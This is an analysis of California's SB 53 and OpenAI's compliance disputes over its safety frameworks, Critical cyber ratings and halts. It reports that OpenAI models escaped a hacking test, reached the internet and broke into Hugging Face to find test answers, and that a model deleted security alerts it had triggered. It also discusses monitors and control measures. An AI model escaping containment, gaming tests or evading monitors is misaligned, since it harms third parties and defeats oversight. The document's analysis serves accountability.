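Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced the company to keep its old promise to pause, but California has since gained some power to enforce such commitments. Under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), large developers still write their own safety frameworks, but since 1 January 2026 they have been legally required to follow them. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that caught xAI missing its deadline, has twice accused OpenAI of violating its framework, in February 2026 over a coding model and in September over three more releases. OpenAI denied it both times. The Midas Project had the stronger case in February and was about half right in September, but neither complaint has led to a publicly known penalty.

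### What the law requires

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom signed SB 53 only after Wiener had softened it to overcome industry opposition. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The requirement to comply matters most here, because a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as the embarrassment it risked in 2025.

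The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a company of this size five main duties:

- It must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside testers, and how it handles the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. The company picks the thresholds and the safeguards itself.
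- By the day it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as this report.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it is following its framework. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.
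- It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

SB 53's deadline for reports would have settled most of the 2025 arguments about late safety documents. But a company can still argue, as Google did, that a release was only experimental, because the law does not count giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment. That defence would be hard to make for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

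SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

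A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue to collect the penalty. A watchdog group that finds a breach can publish it or write to Bonta's office but cannot take the company to court under SB 53. The law also does not require an outside audit. The law's main source of inside information is employees, since it protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

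The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. Most incidents count only if somebody is killed or injured, or if a catastrophic risk has come about. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can also count, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. That is probably right, but the exclusion for evaluations is a weak reason for it, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would escape.

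According to Gallagher's article presenting The Midas Project's findings, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good ones. Gallagher thinks he is probably right about lawmakers, but that companies have shown they write weak standards for themselves. She adds that a $1 million fine would not deter a company valued at $730 billion.

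New York and the European Union have comparable rules. New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but signatories use it to show they are meeting binding duties under the EU's AI Act. They send their framework and a report on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, which for OpenAI would be far more than $1 million.

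### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In one of OpenAI's tests, which simulates attacks on a whole computer network, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

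Most of those safeguards were aimed at human hackers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, built an automatic monitor to screen conversations about hacking, and asked the heaviest users of risky features to verify their identity. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the monitor and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI promised to fix them but did not consider them a reason to delay the release.

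The Midas Project was asking about a different safeguard, protection against the model's own misbehaviour, which must be in place before a model rated High in cybersecurity is widely used inside the company. A model skilled at hacking might copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage its research. OpenAI admitted in the system card that this protection was incomplete. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but it reviewed what a model had done only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which its staff argue that a model's safeguards are good enough.

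Both sides agreed that OpenAI did not have the full safeguards, but they disagreed about whether it needed them. OpenAI wrote in the same system card that it had "recently realized" its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a serious cyberattack from start to finish without a person directing it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The spokesperson was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

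The passages at issue are short enough to compare.

| Question | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does OpenAI owe safeguards against a misaligned model? | For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity | When High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where does long-range autonomy come in? | In the explanation of the risk, and in a separate list of abilities OpenAI is studying | As a condition for the requirement |
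| How can OpenAI show that a model lacks it? | With tests of long-range autonomy | With proxy tests, because OpenAI has no robust ones |

### Whether the wording was ambiguous

The link with autonomy predates the release. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in OpenAI's 2025 framework, in the column of the cybersecurity table that describes the risk. According to that column, a model that can get past a sandbox or a monitor could undermine all of OpenAI's other protections if it can also act alone for a long time. If the danger depends on both abilities, it is reasonable to think that the safeguard does too. OpenAI's entry on long-range autonomy in its list of research categories offers some support as well, since it can be read as calling for a report on misalignment only when a model has this ability and a High rating in some tracked category.

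But the next column, which sets out what OpenAI must do, has no such condition. The omission matters because the framework provides elsewhere for a model that is good at hacking but cannot act alone. An appendix lists five kinds of claim that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. The first is that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy.

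This makes the critics' reading fit the whole document better. On their reading, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers the requirement, and OpenAI can then meet it by proving that the model can't act alone. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy never triggers the requirement, so the first claim in the appendix would be almost redundant for cybersecurity. The difference matters because the critics' reading required OpenAI to have good evidence that the model lacked autonomy, and OpenAI had just written that it did not have "robust evaluations" for this.

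OpenAI also applied different standards of evidence to two very similar abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole attacks, which is one route to that rating. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability, even though its own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs. The two abilities aren't identical, since long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack calls for it.

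The system card has evidence pointing both ways:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours.
- In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to get into the security system, and deleted the alerts it had set off. OpenAI wrote that its results across the scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
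- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.
- Apollo Research found that it rarely deceived people covertly, although it was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models.

This evidence makes it quite plausible that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied, argued that the model lacked this autonomy, and admitted that its evidence came from imperfect tests. Critics would have found that argument weak, but OpenAI would have followed its framework's procedure.

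Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, and that the company's previous, weaker model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

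The good-faith exception in SB 53 would help OpenAI if Bonta accused it of misleading the public, for instance by announcing that it was activating "the associated safeguards" when one of them was missing. The exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework. A judge might still hesitate to punish a company for a reading of its own document that was wrong but not absurd, especially as nobody has shown that the missing safeguard did any harm.

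SB 53 also has a procedure for changing a framework, and adding a condition to a safety requirement looks like a material change. OpenAI would presumably answer that it was only explaining what it had always meant. If that answer is enough, companies could avoid the duty to publish an amended framework by calling every amendment a clarification.

Google had a similar dispute with The Midas Project that month. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done more safety tests. A week after the update, Google released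 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. If that inference is correct, Google probably should have published a report a week earlier.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. On 14 September, eleven days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI had promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The group said OpenAI had published no tiers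 for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra.

The group was right that the tiers were missing, but OpenAI had promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it had not promised to publish the number. Harmful manipulation has no tiers, only a paragraph explaining that OpenAI is still working out its approach. The rest of the comparison depends on how much of each category OpenAI already covers in the Preparedness Framework, which it uses for its system cards.

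| Category in the legal document | Its tiers | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Tier 2 is close to High, and Tier 3 has the same definition as Critical |
| CBRN weapons | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical for biology and chemistry; nuclear and radiological risks have no thresholds |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None, though AI self-improvement overlaps with it |
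| Harmful manipulation | None | None; OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 |

For cyber offence, the complaint is largely about documentation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gave Astra's Critical rating, and readers can work out that this means Tier 3 by comparing the two documents. OpenAI should have stated the tier itself, but it did not hide the risk.

The complaint is much stronger on loss of control, which is one of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53. OpenAI's legal framework describes this as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from this risk, without the qualifier "where appropriate and practicable". If OpenAI made this estimate for its new models, SB 53 requires it to summarise the assessment and the result by the day of release. If it did not, it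 failed to follow its framework.

OpenAI might reply that the alignment tests in its system cards are that summary. These tests are relevant because they check whether a model misbehaves, but their results don't show how severe or how likely OpenAI thinks a loss of control would be. The tiers were supposed to provide a scale for this. OpenAI called the tiers exploratory, so they may change, but it didn't say it would leave them unused in the meantime.

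OpenAI also had an interest in staying vague about Astra's tier, because either Tier 1 or Tier 2 would have been uncomfortable to publish. This may not be why it published none. A model reaches Tier 2 when it is broadly as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Putting Astra in Tier 1 would have meant claiming, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, that the company's best model was not close to an expert's ability. Putting it in Tier 2 would have cast doubt on the monitors that OpenAI relies on to catch Astra's dangerous actions.

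OpenAI's reply addressed none of this. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company was "confident" it was complying with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulations. That description understates the newer document's role, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow it.

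### One framework for the law and another for everything else

OpenAI has reasons to keep its Preparedness Framework separate from its SB 53 document. The framework applies to models regardless of how much computing power was used to train them, whereas SB 53 applies only above a fixed amount. If every sentence in the framework could lead to a fine, OpenAI's lawyers would probably want to remove the most ambitious ones. Having two documents lets the company promise more than the law requires.

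But the separation also means that breaking the more detailed promises is no longer clearly illegal. In February, The Midas Project could base its complaint on the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI reportedly disputed what that document meant, not whether the law applied to it. The disputed requirement does not appear in the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini's article says that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but that framework only promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to the model and how OpenAI releases it. If OpenAI now put a High model into wide internal use without safeguards against misalignment, critics could cite the Preparedness Framework, but they would struggle to show that the breach violated SB 53.

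The Preparedness Framework still has some legal force. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, in any document. OpenAI also wrote that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the one SB 53 requires refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes decisions about releases. Bonta could argue that OpenAI had made that appendix binding, but it would be harder to argue this about the cybersecurity table.

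Anthropic did something similar first. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, even though it had endorsed the bill as a way to make companies spell out how they manage risk. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had not offered as its framework under the law. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

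xAI instead has a single framework, which it rewrote to comply with SB 53. This is easier for outsiders, who don't have to work out which document a promise comes from. It gives the company more reason to promise little, though.

One advantage of the legal documents is that governments have some say in what goes into them. The EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation among the risks that its signatories, including OpenAI, must consider. A year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, it covered the subject again in its legal framework, though it still has no tiers for it.

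### What Bonta did and what OpenAI changed

The Midas Project made its accusations publicly, and neither *Fortune* report on them mentions a formal filing with the state. SB 53 has no special procedure for members of the public to report a breach of a framework. They can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but a missing safeguard or risk tier doesn't count as one.

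In February, Bonta's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attack on Hugging Face finally prompted a public investigation, which opened in September 2026 (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At the end of that month, the office served OpenAI with a subpoena and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

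California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. California used much older laws in its biggest dispute with an AI developer over safety, even though SB 53 had been in effect for nearly eleven months.

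OpenAI has moved towards its critics on some points, though it's hard to credit the complaints for much of this. In February it promised to clarify the disputed wording in a later version of the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, did not address that wording. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

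OpenAI has improved its monitoring more than its wording. In February it reviewed its agents' actions only after the fact. For Astra, it says monitors cover every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing, and trigger a security response that can interrupt dangerous activity. This is much closer to what The Midas Project thought OpenAI was obliged to do for GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's Critical rating explain the change better than the complaint from seven months earlier.

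OpenAI did not add the missing tiers in the weeks after the second complaint. The change log for its Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) has entries for 22 and 29 September. In the first, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. The second is about a new kind of agent built on the model. OpenAI mentioned no risk tier in either, though the first would have been a natural place to give one for loss of control.

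OpenAI has also asked California to add rules to SB 53, as *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, one of these rules would strengthen security throughout a model's development, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls". The safeguard that OpenAI argued in February it was not yet required to have serves a very similar purpose. An explicit state rule would be better than the clause in the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI could not decide on its own what the rule was intended to mean.

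## The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level

The safeguard that OpenAI and The Midas Project argued about in February was for a model that could get past the company's controls and act alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did both. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, the models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. No person had told them to attack anyone.

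OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the attack on 21 July. Critics soon focused on the firmest promise in its Preparedness Framework, to stop development at the Critical level.

### What OpenAI promised to do at Critical

In OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about);
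- devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a broad goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, "specified" weakens this promise, because the halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard, whether or not the safeguards work or an outsider has approved them. The framework partly makes up for this by separately requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

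The framework also leaves open whether "development" means work on that one model, on its successors, or on all of OpenAI's most advanced systems. Its detailed examples of safeguards cover only the High level. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Whether the July models were Critical

Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the more capable of the two models involved, which OpenAI had not released, "looks awfully like" it met the definition of Critical. He told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that he wanted to know whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said "a plain reading" of the definition "would say yes", because the models had worked alone over a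 weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

Johnston also pointed out a weakness in his own reading. The phrase "all severity levels" might require the worst kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core, and it was unclear whether the flaws used in July were that serious.

That doubt affects only the first definition. The second has no severity test and fits the attack better, since the models worked out their own way through the systems of two companies. On 21 July OpenAI had concluded that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". It could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, or that many cooperating agents had achieved more than one could alone, but it made neither argument.

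OpenAI never answered Calvin's question directly. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the attack on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson told Nolan that the incident was "unprecedented" and that a technical report would follow. On 28 July OpenAI added that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. It also promised to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework.

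OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, summarises the investigation. It calls the attack a "warning shot" and discusses the causes at length, but does not give the prototype a rating. A week later OpenAI called Astra the first model it was placing at Critical, which implies that it had never placed the prototype there.

OpenAI may have had decent grounds for this. It described the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, which it had rated High. It also shut the prototype down, which is roughly what a halt would have required for the prototype. But a Critical rating would have made the halt an obligation and raised the question of whether OpenAI had to stop work on other models of similar ability.

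Whether OpenAI broke its own rules before the attack also depends largely on the rating. If the prototype was only High, OpenAI had to have safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment", and it could argue that a test is not a deployment. If it was Critical, OpenAI had to have them throughout development, including in tests.

OpenAI had left its usual protections off to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many of its training runs but not these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its improved monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Johnston asked "where are the safeguards now". He argued that a model that had worked alone for days clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said was missing in February. He was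 right about the autonomy, but his complaint could still fail because OpenAI distinguishes testing from deployment.

Critics have a better complaint that doesn't depend on the Critical rating. For High models, OpenAI requires staff on call around the clock to "detect, triage, and respond to security incidents rapidly". In late May, an internal team noticed a model getting internet access it should not have had. Security staff fixed part of the problem in early July without seeing how serious it was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. It has admitted that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. One failure doesn't prove that a company lacked the required procedures, but this admission gives critics a much stronger case than a dispute about what "all severity levels" means.

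### The partial halt in August

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions immediately after the attack. It stopped using its most advanced models for research jobs where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it planned to release.

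The framework became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, which had no part in the attack, had done so well on hacking tests that the company could not "rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

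That is a fair account of one rule, which requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical. But critics were quoting a different clause, which requires a halt. Whether that clause applied on 7 August depends on when a model counts as Critical. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious in August, it would have stopped all work on Astra until it had a Critical standard.

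OpenAI's best defence is that the new controls were the standard, so work that met them could continue. This reading fits the word "specified". However, OpenAI announced the controls and its doubts about Astra on the same day, and under this reading the promised halt did not affect any work that already met the controls.

The pauses were still substantial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned. The company now monitored all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If an alert suggested that a model had broken through an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI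 estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it covered.

OpenAI also said that day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had said it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still working on the update two weeks before it gave Astra that rating. The delay still mattered because the new version could have shown outsiders what safeguards a Critical model needed. Instead, they had to piece this together from blog posts.

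On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. It already suspected that Astra was Critical, but it did not announce that rating until four days later. The restart was consistent with the framework only if OpenAI had fully specified its new standards before it resumed training. The company says the new requirements were in place, but outsiders cannot check this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had observed on 19 August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, despite their delays and pauses.

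### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. The framework allows OpenAI to release such a model once its leadership judges the safeguards good enough, which readers who knew only the phrase "halt further development" might not have expected.

To justify the rating, OpenAI described expert tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Astra gained full control of the operating system, which is close to the severity that Johnston thought the July attack might have lacked. But the definition refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI described only a few. OpenAI was right to read the threshold cautiously, but if it had read the July evidence as cautiously, it would have struggled to justify rating the prototype below the threshold.

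OpenAI published two main results to show that the safeguards worked:

- In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests based on the July attack, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried to in 56% of tests.

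The first result means that more than one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI also has other filters and looks more closely at users it considers risky. The second is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the test around a failure it already knew about and had trained Astra to stay within its instructions, so a good score is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and planned to extend access to defensive security teams.

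The release was therefore consistent with the framework as written, if the safeguards were as good as OpenAI believed. OpenAI didn't use its clause about rivals to justify weaker safeguards. But it saved the fuller evidence for the system card, which it planned to publish at launch, so outsiders had little chance to question the decision beforehand. The Midas Project's later complaint about Astra's missing risk tiers concerned a different document, the one OpenAI wrote for SB 53.

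### The September pause and the November rules

On 20 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public heard about it late; 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had announced a pause that day.

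This was the closest OpenAI came to the halt that critics had asked for in July, but nothing in the framework clearly required it. OpenAI had promised only to review its safeguards if it found evidence that they were not working as expected, and it deserves credit for going further. The new escape suggests that OpenAI was too confident in August, when it decided that its research systems were secure enough to restart the large run.

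During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for future training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any such reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star".

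Under the guidelines, several senior managers should review the argument, and each should be able to veto the run. In their performance reviews, managers responsible for a run should also answer for any accidents. The vetoes would be a real change, because the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group. But all the managers would be OpenAI employees, and the guidelines are recommendations that OpenAI expects to revise.

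On 18 November OpenAI published firmer rules for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place offline, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output must end within 35 seconds. The August rules gave staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was real, so a dangerous job could still run for much longer than 35 seconds if nothing stopped it automatically.

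The new rules apply from the research stage, which closes the gap that the July attack exposed. OpenAI can no longer answer a complaint about an unsafe test by saying that it had not deployed the model.

They also give critics something definite to quote. A training run with internet access or a shutdown that took two minutes would plainly break the rule, whereas people can argue about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But only OpenAI can see its training runs or time its shutdowns, so outsiders would probably learn of a breach from OpenAI itself, an employee, or another victim.

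### Why OpenAI acted

The attack best explains most of these steps. OpenAI isolated its research systems, cut their internet access and extended its monitoring to tests, which addressed the weaknesses its models had exploited. Its September pause also followed an escape. OpenAI told reporters in August that the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack but part of a broader tightening as models improved. That may be true, but OpenAI did not make these changes in May, when a team first saw a model reach the internet.

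The framework seems to have mattered most on 7 August. Critics could not have demanded that OpenAI act on Astra's test results because they had no access to them. OpenAI had a written definition of Critical that the results might meet, and within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical, it said so publicly and restricted work on the model. It might have been nearly as cautious without a framework, so soon after the attack. But without a published threshold, it would have had less reason to tell the public, and critics would have had no standard to apply to the release.

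Outside pressure had a smaller effect, which is easier to see in what OpenAI disclosed than in what it paused. OpenAI promised a technical report on 24 July, the day *Fortune* reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the attack. The next day, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its report in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one on the models' behaviour.

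Calvin and Johnston may also have won a small concession. OpenAI's first announcement did not mention the Preparedness Framework, but three days after Nolan's article, OpenAI promised to review the findings under that framework, though it may already have been planning to. The critics did not get what they mainly wanted, which was a rating for the prototype or an explanation of why it was not Critical.

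The trade news site Forkast noted in August that a proposed Kill Switch Act was before Congress. California's investigation came too late to explain the August pauses, but it may have influenced the November rules. The state sued over the attack only days before those rules, which OpenAI had been working on since at least September.

There is little evidence that OpenAI's staff forced the pauses. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes a researcher known online as Roon as "spooked". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency", but he is part of the company's leadership.

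The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across other teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders of this research all reported to its head of safety. Employees may have argued hard for a full halt in July, or for a Critical rating for the prototype, but OpenAI's public accounts describe the company's decisions and not any internal arguments against them.

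## Lawsuits that quote the companies' own safety statements

A company that publishes a safety promise takes a legal risk even where no statute requires it to keep the promise, because older consumer protection laws may treat false public statements about how it runs its business as deception. California used this argument against OpenAI in November 2026. Four other suits, or groups of suits, filed since June also depend on what AI companies or their leaders have said about safety. All are at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the merits.

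| Suit | Filed in 2026 | Statements at issue | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive | 1 June | Advertising and safety pages for ChatGPT | OpenAI hid serious risks |
| Chatbot subscribers against four developers | 18 September | Leaders' public support for slowing AI down | Competitors made an illegal agreement |
| Eight states against OpenAI | 14 October | Assurances that ChatGPT was safe, above all for children | It was not safe |
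| Public Citizen and others against five developers | November | Leaders' warnings of catastrophe | The companies are knowingly endangering the public |
| California against OpenAI | 16 November | Assurances about monitoring and secure testing | OpenAI misled and endangered the public |

### The legal mechanism and its precedents

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" has a looser meaning here than in criminal law. The attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

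The best-known test of how far such lawsuits can reach is *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s campaigners accused Nike of having its shoes made in Asian sweatshops. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents that its suppliers obeyed local wage and safety laws and did not abuse their workers. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued in 1998, alleging that these statements were false. Nike argued that the statements were part of a public debate, in which the First Amendment protects even some false statements.

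The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky in May 2002, by four votes to three. It held that a business's statements are commercial speech when they make factual claims about its own operations to likely customers in order to promote sales. Commercial speech has no constitutional protection if it is misleading. The court did not decide whether Nike had told the truth, because the lower courts had dismissed the case before trial.

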